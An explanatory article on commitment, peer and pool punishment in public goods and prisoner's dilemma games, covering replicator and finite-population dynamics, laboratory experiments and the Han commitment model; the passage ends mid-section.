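# Commitment and punishment in public goods and prisoner's dilemma games

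## What are the two games, and how do researchers study which behaviour spreads?

In a social dilemma, each person gains by holding back effort or money, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. Fisheries, clean air and public pensions are standard examples. Game theorists have studied two broad remedies. People can ask each other for a commitment before they act, with compensation due from anyone who breaks it, or they can wait and punish those who didn't cooperate. Both remedies take resources to run, and both allow some people to benefit without contributing. Much of the theory about how the remedies compare, and what happens when people combine them, uses two simple games and evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that tracks which behaviours spread through a population.

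### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the penalty. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection is then the better choice whatever the partner does, because T > R and P > S, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can respond to a defection in a later round.

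The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with only two numbers in it. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 2 | 0 |

Defecting saves exactly 1, the cost c, in either column. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that other prisoner's dilemmas need not share this property of the donation game. It keeps the algebra short and is one reason so many results in this field are inequalities in b and c.

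### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players either pays c into a common pool or pays nothing. All n players then share r times the pool equally, including those who paid nothing. Each contribution therefore returns rc/n to the person who made it. When r is smaller than n, the contributor gets back less than c, and *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) gives the net loss as c(1 − r/n).

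In a public goods game with five players, a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1, each contribution returns 0.6 to every player, so the giver loses 0.4 and the other four gain 0.6 each. If everyone contributes, each player finishes with 2. If one player holds back, the multiplied pool is 12, and the free-rider finishes with 2.4 while the four contributors finish with 1.4 each. The free-rider gains 0.4 by holding back, and the rest of the group loses 2.4 in total. A lone contributor among four defectors loses 0.4 and gives each of them 0.6. With a multiplier above 5 there would be no dilemma, because givers would get back more than they contributed.

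Laboratory games often use numbers close to these. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) put subjects in groups of five, let them contribute €0.50 a round and multiplied the pool by 3.1.

### Punishment, commitment and the symbols for their costs

In peer punishment, one player pays a cost k after the game to impose a fine f on another. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, k was €0.50 and f was €1.00. A peer punisher pays once for each person punished, and pays nothing if everybody cooperated. In pool punishment, players pay into a punishment fund before they know whether anyone will defect, and they pay the same amount whether the fund ends up fining four people or none. The experimenters described pool punishment to their subjects as "police".

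A second-order free-rider contributes to the public good but leaves the punishing to others. This player benefits from the cooperation that punishers maintain and saves k each time there is a defector to punish. Punishment is thus itself a kind of public good, and *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes it as open to the same free-rider problem it was meant to solve. Some defectors also punish cooperators.

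*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a commitment made before the game. A proposer pays an arrangement cost a and asks the partner to agree to cooperate. If the partner refuses, the two do not play and both earn nothing. If the partner accepts and then defects, the partner owes the proposer compensation d. Unlike punishment, compensation is owed only by someone who agreed to the terms, and it goes to the injured party. Commitment does not guarantee cooperation, since a player can refuse to commit or can cooperate only when someone else has paid a.

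Papers use such different symbols for these four amounts that their formulas are easy to misread. Han and colleagues write ε for a cost and δ for its effect on the defector, whichever mechanism they are discussing. *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (Han and Lenaerts, 2016) adds the subscript 1 for commitment and 2 for punishment. *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* (Han, 2016) reverses the subscripts. All formulas from here on use the letters in the second column.

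| Quantity | Symbol | Han and colleagues | Han and Lenaerts | Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of arranging a commitment | a | ε | ε1 | ε2 |
| Compensation for breaking it | d | δ | δ1 | δ2 |
| Cost of punishing | k | ε | ε2 | ε1 |
| Fine on the punished player | f | δ | δ2 | δ1 |

### What "evolution" means in these models

Traulsen and Hauert distinguish a genetic reading of evolutionary game theory, in which successful types leave more offspring, from a cultural one, in which people copy those who are doing well. The commitment models use the cultural reading, so a payoff stands for social success and a strategy spreads because others imitate it. A player looks at someone else's payoff and sometimes switches to that person's strategy, without working out the best reply to the situation.

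The evidence that real people behave this way is weaker than the assumption's popularity might suggest. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* compared several copying rules with what subjects did in the laboratory. Subjects' choices matched the previous action of their highest-earning neighbour about 75 per cent of the time. But defection was almost always the highest-earning action that subjects could see, so a subject who defected for any other reason would also have looked like an imitator.

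### Replicator dynamics: very large populations

The older of the two standard methods treats the population as infinite, so that chance plays no part. Let x be the share of players using some strategy, π that strategy's average payoff and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population. The replicator equation sets the rate of change of x at

x(π − π̄).

In the replicator equation, a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the average payoff and less common if it earns less. The same equation follows if players copy better-performing strategies with a probability proportional to the payoff they expect to gain.

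In the donation game, suppose a share x of the population cooperates. A defector earns bx on average and a cooperator earns bx − c. The cooperator therefore earns c less at every value of x, and the equation becomes −cx(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types are present. The benefit b does not appear in this expression, so cooperation declines at a rate set by its cost, however large the benefit. With c = 1, a population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has about 6 per cent after five units of time. The public goods game behaves the same way, with the net loss c(1 − r/n) in place of c.

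Other pairs of strategies can behave differently. If each strategy does better against itself than the other does against it, there is a tipping point, and whichever strategy is common enough at the start will take over. If each does better than the other when rare, the population settles into a stable mixture. If the two always earn identical payoffs, their shares of the population have no tendency to change, a neutral case that matters a good deal in finite populations.

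### Imitation in finite populations

The second method, which most of the commitment papers use, follows a population of fixed size N and lets chance in. At each step the model draws two players at random. The first compares payoffs with the second and adopts the second player's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule, a formula borrowed from statistical physics:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(payoff of the other − own payoff))).

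The parameter β measures how strongly payoffs influence whether players copy each other. At β = 0, players have a 50% chance of copying, whatever the payoffs. At very large β, they always copy anyone who earns more and never anyone who earns less. In between, they sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake.

Suppose now that one player using strategy A appears in a population where all the others use B. Imitation will eventually make the population uniform again, and the chance that it ends up all A is the fixation probability, ρ_A. To find it, let γ_j be the ratio between the chance of losing an A player and the chance of gaining one when there are j of them. Each extra A player raises A's chance of eventual takeover by some increment, and each increment is γ_j times the one before. The increments must add up to 1, because N players of type A have already taken over. So the first increment,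 which is the chance for a single A player, comes to

ρ_A = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the last term is the product of all N − 1 ratios. Under the Fermi rule each γ_j is simply e^(−β × A's payoff advantage at that point). If neither strategy has an advantage, every ratio is 1 and ρ_A = 1/N.

Han and colleagues illustrate their model with N = 100, β = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 1. A defector then earns about 1.02 more than a cooperator, whatever the proportion of each in the population. The difference is slightly more than c because a defector has one more cooperator to meet than a cooperator does. A cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches with probability 0.525. This small bias accumulates over many comparisons, so a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators about 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if neither behaviour had an advantage. A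 lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors about four times in a million.

### Rare mutation and the stationary distribution

Imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out. Modellers therefore add mutation, also called exploration, in which a player occasionally switches to a random strategy without copying anyone. If this happens rarely enough, each new strategy either disappears or takes over before the next one arrives, so the population never contains more than two strategies at once.

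This means a model with five strategies needs only five states, "everyone uses strategy 1" and so on, plus the probabilities of moving between them. With s strategies, the probability of moving from state i to state j is the probability that the mutant is of type j, which is 1/(s − 1), multiplied by the probability that this mutant takes over. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. These moves leave it unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix of transition probabilities. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) and the earlier commitment papers follow the same procedure.

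Traulsen and Hauert add loners to the public goods game, players who sit out for a modest fixed income, and assume very strong imitation. A single defector then always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors, who earn nothing from each other. A single cooperator takes over a population of loners only half the time, because it has no one to play with and gains an advantage only once a second cooperator appears. Each mutant is equally likely to be either of the two types not already present, so a mutation moves the population out of cooperation with probability 1/2, out of defection with probability 1/2, and out of the loner state with probability 1/4. Because the population leaves the loner state half as readily as the other two, it spends 50 per cent of its time there and 25 per cent each in cooperation and defection. Without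 loners, it would spend practically all its time in defection.

### The risk-dominance test

Fixation probabilities usually need a computer. For a quick comparison of two strategies, researchers ask which takeover is easier, A replacing B or B replacing A. Write π(A,B) for what an A player earns against a B player. In a large population, A risk-dominates B when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

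The left side is what A earns from one meeting with each type, and the right side is what B earns from the same two meetings. The condition works because a takeover must pass through every mix of the two strategies, from one A player to N − 1, and averaged over those mixes, an opponent is equally likely to be either type. Traulsen and Hauert show that under the Fermi rule the condition gives the right answer for any strength of imitation. When there is a tipping point between the strategies, the condition also identifies the one that wins from the wider range of starting points.

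Plain defection satisfies the inequality against plain cooperation. With defection as A, the left side is 0 + b and the right side is −c + (b − c), or b − 2c, so the inequality reduces to 2c > 0, which holds for any positive cost. At b = 2 and c = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. Any arrangement meant to sustain cooperation has to change these payoffs enough to reverse the inequality, and most of the conditions on a, d, k and f in the literature come from substituting the changed payoffs into it.

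Passing this test means only that A replaces B more readily than B replaces A. Both events may still be very unlikely. When imitation is weak and A needs between a third and a half of the population to get past the tipping point, A risk-dominates B even though a lone A player has less than the neutral 1/N chance of taking over. The test also compares only two strategies at a time. A strategy can beat every kind of defector and still lose ground to a third type that the defectors then exploit.

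### What rare mutation leaves out

A model that assumes everyone in a population uses the same strategy cannot represent lasting mixtures of strategies. In many games this causes little error. But if each strategy does better when rare, the time until one disappears grows exponentially with population size, and new mutants will arrive long before then. A real population would then stay mixed even though the model shows it as uniform.

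It therefore matters how rare mutation must be. Traulsen and Hauert require a rate well below 1/N², where N is the population size. For a population of 100, that means well below one in 10,000. Other papers give no figure. For example, *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) uses the limit in which the rate shrinks to zero, a common assumption in the field. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011) measures the error as the difference between the true stationary distribution and the simplified one, and treats games with stable mixtures as a separate case.

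Assuming that mutation is rare can change a model's conclusions as well as their precision. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) compared mutation rates in public goods games with and without punishers and loners. When mutation was rare, cooperation could survive only if players were free to stay out of the game. At moderate mutation rates, cooperation could reach high levels even when everyone had to take part.

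## How well does peer punishment work on its own?

A player who cares only about money never pays to fine someone once the game is over, because the contributions can no longer change, nobody in the group receives the fine, and the punisher loses k. Other players can foresee this, so standard economic theory predicts that the option to punish will not affect contributions. Laboratory subjects behave differently, at least in some places and at some prices of punishment.

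### The founding experiments

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some students kept the same three partners throughout, while others joined a newly drawn group every round.

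In the punishment rounds, students saw what the others had contributed and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and all ten cost 30. A free-rider among three full contributors earned 44 tokens, so one point took away 4.4 tokens and ten points took away all 44.

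| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of the students contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended, whichever condition came first.

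Self-interest explains little of this punishment. The computer shuffled the order in which it listed the others' contributions, so nobody could follow one person from round to round, and students in changing groups had almost no chance of meeting the same partners again. The fixed groups are weaker evidence about motives, since a punisher there could hope for better behaviour later. Students also tended to target low contributors. Someone in a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

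In further experiments, published in 2002, the same two economists made sure no two subjects met twice. Cooperation again flourished when subjects could punish each other and broke down when they couldn't. The economists attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders, since the punishers had nothing to gain.

### What punishment costs a group

Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group richer, because punishment costs both the punisher and the person punished. In Fehr and Gächter's game, each contributed token created a net gain of 0.6 for the group. A fine of 3 that costs the punisher 1 takes 4 from the group, which cancels the gain from nearly seven extra contributed tokens.

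Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied how much a punished player lost for each unit the punisher spent, from one unit to four. People contributed more when this loss was larger. At the high end, groups reached almost full cooperation and earned more than they would have without punishment. Below a certain threshold, contributions fell over time despite the punishment, and the option to punish only reduced people's earnings.

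Egas and Riedl, in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (2008), varied the punisher's cost and the fine on the punished player. Cooperation lasted only when punishing was cheap and the fine was large. But earnings were lowest in that condition, because the fines and fees destroyed more money than the extra cooperation produced.

The length of the game may account for some of this disagreement. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that groups with punishment often earn less at first, but their earnings tend to rise as cooperation spreads and fewer people need punishing. When Gächter and colleagues ran the game for fifty rounds in 2008, punishment raised earnings as well as contributions. These results are more encouraging for people who deal with each other repeatedly, such as neighbours and colleagues, than for people who will meet only a few times.

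### How large must the fine be?

A threshold of this kind also comes out of the donation game. Take a punisher who cooperates and then pays k to fine any partner who defected. Two punishers earn b − c each. A punisher who meets a defector earns −c − k, and the defector earns b − f. Two defectors earn nothing. The risk-dominance test therefore favours punishers when

(b − c) + (−c − k) > (b − f) + 0,

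which simplifies to

f > k + 2c.

Over the two meetings in the test, the punisher pays c twice and k once, while the defector pays a single fine. The benefit b cancels out, so making cooperation more valuable does not reduce the fine required. With c = 1 and k = 1, the fine must exceed 3. A fine of 2 fails the test, even though it is more than a defector saves by not cooperating.

Larger groups need smaller fines because several punishers can fine the same defector, while each player contributes only once per game. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent condition for a public goods game with n players. The fine f must exceed k by 2/(n − 1) times the contributor's net loss, c(1 − r/n). In the earlier five-player example, where the net loss is 0.4, f needs to exceed k by only 0.2.

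### Why punishers rarely take over, and rarely last

Passing the test does not explain how punishers first become common. A lone punisher among defectors gets nothing in return for cooperating, and then pays to fine everyone else. In the spatial models that *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews, the cost of punishing is highest for a punisher surrounded by defectors.

In a large population playing the donation game, punishers earn more than defectors only when they make up more than (c + k)/(f + k) of the population. This threshold is 40 per cent when c = k = 1 and the fine f is 4. In the finite population of 100 used earlier, a single punisher among defectors takes over about once in 1,900 cases, compared with once in 100 for a neutral mutant.

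How well peer punishment works depends largely on how defectors react. In the simulations of *When Punishment Pays* (2013), defectors responded to punishment by cooperating, which allowed punishers to spread in a population that started with none. The population settled at about 94 per cent cooperation, with roughly half of all players willing to punish. Real subjects often respond to fines too, but a punisher benefits only if they meet the reformed defector again.

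Once punishers have taken over, nobody defects, so they have nobody to punish. A cooperator who would never punish anyone then earns b − c, the same as the punishers, and can spread by chance. In a population of 100, one such cooperator has a 1 per cent chance of replacing all the punishers. Defectors can then return without being punished, and each has the same 9.7 per cent chance of taking over as before.

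These takeover probabilities determine the stationary distribution for the three behaviours. With a fine of 4, above the threshold of 3, the population spends about 94 per cent of its time in defection and less than 6 per cent as punishers. With a fine of 10, it still spends about 53 per cent of its time in defection. A heavier fine helps punishers against defectors but not against cooperators who leave the punishing to others.

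Punishers would do better if they had some advantage over plain cooperators when no one defects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, allow the multiplier to depend on who is in the group. When payoffs only weakly influence imitation, the multipliers for all-cooperator and all-punisher groups are the only ones that matter. A higher return in all-punisher groups favours punishment. The model doesn't explain why a group would produce more merely because its members are willing to punish.

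### When people punish cooperators

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) cast doubt on whether Fehr and Gächter's results hold for people in general. In this study, 1,120 students in 16 cities played much the same game. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, again with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

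| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Dnipropetrovs'k | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston and almost tripled them in Melbourne, but did not raise them in Muscat, Riyadh or Athens. The increase was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 cities, and the gap between the most and least cooperative cities grew from 6.6 tokens to 12.3.

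The cities differed only modestly in how harshly people punished free-riders, but a great deal in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. In some cities, subjects punished these people as harshly as they punished free-riders. Subjects contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90), and fines on low contributors did less to change their behaviour there. That makes sense if a person who contributes more can expect a fine anyway.

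Revenge seems to be one motive for antisocial punishment. Subjects never learned who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors, and across the whole sample those who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Revenge can't be the only motive, because this link was clear in only seven of the individual cities. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only one group of students per city, these correlations are weak evidence about cause. But peer punishment worked worst where courts and police were weak, which is evidence against the hope that it can replace them.

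Most evolutionary models had assumed that antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, does not occur. Rand and colleagues (2010) dropped that assumption in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, which models players who interact only with their neighbours. Earlier models had found that this kind of spatial structure helps punishment and cooperation evolve together. But when defectors could punish cooperators too, selection sometimes favoured defectors who did, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. Later models use prior commitments to protect cooperators from antisocial punishment.

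### Paying for punishment in advance

While everyone contributes, peer punishers look exactly like cooperators who would never punish, so nobody can identify and fine these second-order free-riders. Pool punishment avoids this problem because the fund has a record of who paid into it. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund and colleagues (2010) let peer punishers and pool punishers compete. Pool punishers could prevail if the fund also fined people who contributed to the public good but not to the fund.

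Pool punishment is stable, but pool punishers keep paying for it even if no one has defected for years. A population that settles on it can therefore end up poorer than it would be under peer punishment, if peer punishment were stable too.

The fund also has to be able to pay for its fines. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, tracks the fund's balance in a model where players on a square grid interact with their neighbours. Pool punishers pay a fee of 1. Defectors pay a fine, and cooperators who skip the fee (second-order free-riders) pay half that fine. When the full fine was 1.99, the second-order free-riders drove out the punishers. At 2.01 the punishers drove them out instead, because half the fine was now more than the fee. Once they were gone, the fund could stay solvent with up to half the population defecting,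 whereas even a small number of remaining second-order free-riders was enough to bankrupt it.

In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011), pool punishers on a grid die out once the fee passes a limit that depends on the fine. Peer punishers on the same kind of grid can always eliminate defectors if the fine is large enough.

### Freedom not to play

Another way to make peer punishment work is to let players sit out the game. Hauert and colleagues (2007), in *Via freedom to coercion*, added peer punishers to the public goods game with loners, in which the population cycles from cooperation to defection to sitting out and back again. Punishers, like cooperators, can start to spread among loners, so each cycle gives them another chance, and once established they decline only by drift. When Song and colleagues set the contribution at 1, k at 0.3, f at 1,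 the multiplier at 3 and the loner's income at 1, the population spent 86 per cent of its time as punishers.

The argument assumes that people who opt out (loners) have no effect on those who stay, but Song and colleagues give examples where loners do. Patients who switch to private hospitals shorten the queue at public ones, and an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group takes expertise away. Their model therefore lets each loner add to the public good or take from it.

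With a loner income of 1, helpful loners lowered the multiplier that punishers needed to dominate from 2 to about 1.4, while harmful loners raised it to about 3. At a multiplier of 3, with each loner taking away 1, the population spent 85 per cent of its time as loners and 13 per cent as punishers.

But helpful loners can also stop the mechanism from working. When each loner added 1 to the public good and earned 0.5 for staying out, the population spent almost all its time in defection. Defectors benefited from what the loners provided, so loners no longer replaced them and the cycle stopped. In groups of five, loners risk-dominate defectors only if they earn at least 0.6 times what each of them adds, so 0.5 was slightly too low. When opting out carried a penalty instead of an income, punishers hardly ever appeared, whatever effect the loners had.

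In *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) let cooperators, defectors and loners each punish or spare each of the three types, which makes 24 strategies. They find that punishment then no longer increases cooperation. Cooperators can normally take over a population of loners, so loners protect their position by punishing cooperators. In the earlier model, the freedom to leave helped punishers partly because only cooperators could punish.

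### Punishing only where it works

If outnumbered punishers waste their money, they might do better to save it for groups where cooperation already has some support. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) test this on a grid where each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Ordinary punishers always impose the same fine. Context-sensitive punishers double both the fine and its cost in any of their groups where at least half the members cooperate.

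With a multiplier of 2.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4, defectors no longer dominated once the basic fine reached about 0.46, if punishers doubled their fines in groups where cooperators were in the majority. When Lee and colleagues had punishers double their fines where cooperators were in the minority instead, the threshold rose to 0.54. Doubling worked better at the edge of a cooperative cluster because each neighbour who switched to cooperating helped create a cooperative majority in the next group, whereas the few who switched deep among defectors soon switched back.

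The 15 per cent difference is between the thresholds for two kinds of doubling, although the abstract describes it as a saving over uniform fines. Nor is it straightforwardly a saving in money, since a context-sensitive punisher at the 0.46 threshold imposes a fine of 0.92 in a mostly cooperative group and pays twice the usual cost. The advantage disappeared when the cost of punishing rose above about 0.7, because defectors then won under both rules. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) likewise found that results on a grid depend sensitively on the exact cost and fine, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these thresholds to real institutions.

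### Does costly punishment happen outside the laboratory?

Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, accepts that experimental subjects will pay to punish free-riders, but disputes that this explains cooperation outside experiments. Ethnographic accounts of small societies contain few cases of an individual sacrificing much to punish someone. People in these societies mostly gossip about, ridicule or shun offenders, which requires little sacrifice, or they act together with the group's support.

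One of Fehr and Gächter's examples fits Guala's description of punishment better than their own. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strike-breakers and expelled them from football teams and choirs. Whole communities shared the burden of this punishment.

Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. Consistent with this, laboratory groups punish less as cooperation rises. The rarity of punishment therefore can't show on its own whether punishment sustains cooperation. A better test is to remove the threat and see whether cooperation falls, as it did immediately in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but this is hard to do in a village.

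Evidence from daily life partly supports both sides. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes confronted offenders directly and sometimes relied on gossip or exclusion, depending on how serious the offence was, who had more power and how much they valued the relationship.

People have good reason to avoid punishing others outside the laboratory. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) lists retaliation, injury and lost relationships among the risks, and anonymous experiments remove most of these. Outside the laboratory, a punisher may offset some of the harm by gaining a reputation for fairness. The paper's main finding is awkward for Guala, though, because it suggests that disapproval can't fully replace costly punishment.

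## How does a prior commitment enforce cooperation, and who escapes it?

A lone peer punisher among defectors loses money in every meeting, first by cooperating and then by paying to fine the defector. A player who asks for a commitment beforehand can avoid both losses by refusing to play with anyone who won't promise to cooperate. In their 2013 model, Han and colleagues worked out when this protection is worth the cost of the agreement and which players can still exploit it.

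### One meeting, step by step

Before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one player may propose that both cooperate. Making the proposal credible costs the proposer an amount *a*. In *Evolution of Pairwise Commitment and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and colleagues compare this cost to a lawyer's fee for drawing up a contract.

If the partner refuses, there is no game and the proposer does not pay a. If the partner accepts, the proposer pays a and cooperates. A partner who then defects still collects the benefit b but owes the proposer d.

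When two proposers meet, only one of them needs to pay the cost of the agreement, a. Each is equally likely to pay, so each pays a/2 on average. If neither player proposes, they play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no penalty for defecting.

### Five strategies and their payoffs

The model has one strategy that proposes agreements and four that don't:

| Strategy | If someone offers an agreement | If nobody offers one |
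|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Accepts and cooperates | Offers one, and plays only if the partner accepts |
| Cooperator | Accepts and cooperates | Cooperates |
| Defector | Refuses | Defects |
| Fake committer | Accepts, then defects | Defects |
| Commitment free-rider | Accepts and cooperates | Defects |

Other combinations are possible, such as proposing an agreement and then breaking it. Han and colleagues leave them out because at least one of the five strategies always does better.

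The next table gives each row player's payoff from one meeting with each column player. The numbers in brackets are for the donation game with b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.25 and d = 4, the values Han and colleagues use in their main illustration.

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Commitment free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | b − c − a/2 (0.875) | b − c − a (0.75) | 0 | d − c − a (2.75) | b − c − a (0.75) |
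| **Cooperator** | b − c (1) | b − c (1) | −c (−1) | −c (−1) | −c (−1) |
| **Defector** | 0 | b (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | b − d (−2) | b (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Commitment free-rider** | b − c (1) | b (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom three rows (defectors, fake committers and commitment free-riders) differ only in the first column, which shows payoffs against proposers. All three strategies exploit cooperators and earn nothing from one another. Compensation is so high here that proposers profit when a partner breaks the agreement, earning 2.75 from a fake committer but only 0.875 from another proposer.

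### The two conditions for proposers to prevail

Against a defector, the proposer passes the risk-dominance test when

(b − c − a/2) + 0 > 0 + 0,

or a < 2(b − c). The right-hand side is the total that two players gain by cooperating, so the agreement only has to cost less than it is worth to the pair.

The commitment free-rider is harder to beat. The test becomes

(b − c − a/2) + (b − c − a) > (b − c) + 0,

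which simplifies to

a < 2(b − c)/3.

The agreement must now cost less than a third of what the pair gains. Any cost this low also meets the condition against defectors.

Against the fake committer, the proposer needs

(b − c − a/2) + (d − c − a) > (b − d) + 0,

which simplifies to

d > c + 3a/4.

Compensation appears on both sides of this inequality because the proposer gains d and the fake committer loses it. The threshold is therefore lower than the one for peer punishment, f > k + 2c, where a fine reduces the defector's payoff but gives the punisher nothing.

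With b = 2 and c = 1, the arrangement cost must be below 0.67. Compensation must exceed 1.19 when the arrangement cost is 0.25 and 1.45 when it is 0.6, so a higher arrangement cost requires only slightly more compensation.

### How the defector escapes

A defector refuses every agreement and so never owes the compensation d, however large it is. A peer punisher would fine the same player. But refusing also prevents the defector from exploiting the proposer, so defectors do well only if there are cooperators who will play without asking for a commitment first.

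Proposers can bear a higher cost against defectors here because they learn the partner's answer before paying. *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) describes an earlier model, without commitment free-riders, in which proposers paid a even when the partner refused. This tightens the condition against defectors from a < 2(b − c) to a < 2(b − c)/3. Proposers still did well when agreements cost little. At a cost of 0.05, the population consisted of proposers 77 per cent of the time and defectors 19 per cent. Proposers also remained the most common type in simulations with mutation rates of up to 10 per cent, so this result does not depend on mutation being rare.

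Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, compared proposers who pay in advance with proposers who pay only after an offer is accepted. When proposers pay in advance, a population of defectors is stable because a lone proposer loses the payment on every refused offer. With a cost of 0.25, proposers need to make up about 22 per cent of a very large population before they earn more than defectors. When proposers pay only after acceptance, a lone proposer among defectors earns the same as everyone else, and a second proposer is enough to give both an advantage.

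Players can also escape by accepting a commitment and then leaving the game. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), players could do this without penalty. Many more players accepted the commitment, but most of them then left, and cooperation did not increase. Making defectors pay compensation is therefore not enough if players can avoid it by leaving.

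### Why higher compensation can't stop the commitment free-rider

Commitment free-riders keep every agreement, so they can't be punished for breaking one, but they avoid the cost of arranging agreements. When a free-rider meets a proposer, the free-rider earns 1 and the proposer earns 0.75, a difference equal to the arrangement cost, a.

The compensation d does not appear in any payoff between proposers and free-riders, because free-riders never break a promise. Han and Lenaerts point out that no amount of compensation makes proposers risk-dominant over free-riders once the arrangement cost exceeds 2(b − c)/3.

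Below that limit, proposers also have an advantage. Two proposers always reach an agreement and cooperate, whereas two free-riders defect because neither proposes one. Free-riders save the cost of an agreement, a, when they meet a proposer, but lose the whole gain from cooperation when they meet each other. As a rises, the saving eventually outweighs the loss.

### When the fake committer escapes

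The fake committer escapes only if compensation is too low or nobody collects it. With a = 0.25 and compensation d = 1.1, a fake committer earns 0.9 from a proposer, who loses 0.15. The 0.9 is slightly less than the free-rider's 1, but the compensation is below the threshold of 1.19, and fake committers replace proposers more easily than proposers replace them.

Once compensation is high enough to drive out fake committers, raising it further has little effect. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1 and an arrangement cost of 0.25, the five-strategy model gives these results:

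| Compensation d | Share of time as proposers |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 44% |
| 2.25 | 65% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 14 | 70% |

Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, put the levelling-off point at roughly the arrangement cost plus the benefit of cooperation, which is 2.25 here. This is higher than the risk-dominance threshold of 1.19 because proposers only begin to have an advantage over fake committers at that threshold, and making fake committers rare takes somewhat more compensation.

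### The cycle from proposers to cooperators to defectors

Even when both conditions hold, proposers don't dominate permanently. Plain cooperators, who accept every agreement but never pay to arrange one, replace them most often. In a population of proposers, a single cooperator earns 1 per meeting, while the proposers earn about 0.875. With a = 0.25 and d = 4, that cooperator has a 2 per cent chance of taking over, twice the neutral chance.

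But nobody in a population of cooperators asks for a commitment, so defectors owe no compensation. A single defector of any of the three types, including the commitment free-rider, therefore has the usual 9.7 per cent chance of taking over.

Proposers can return from any of these three states:

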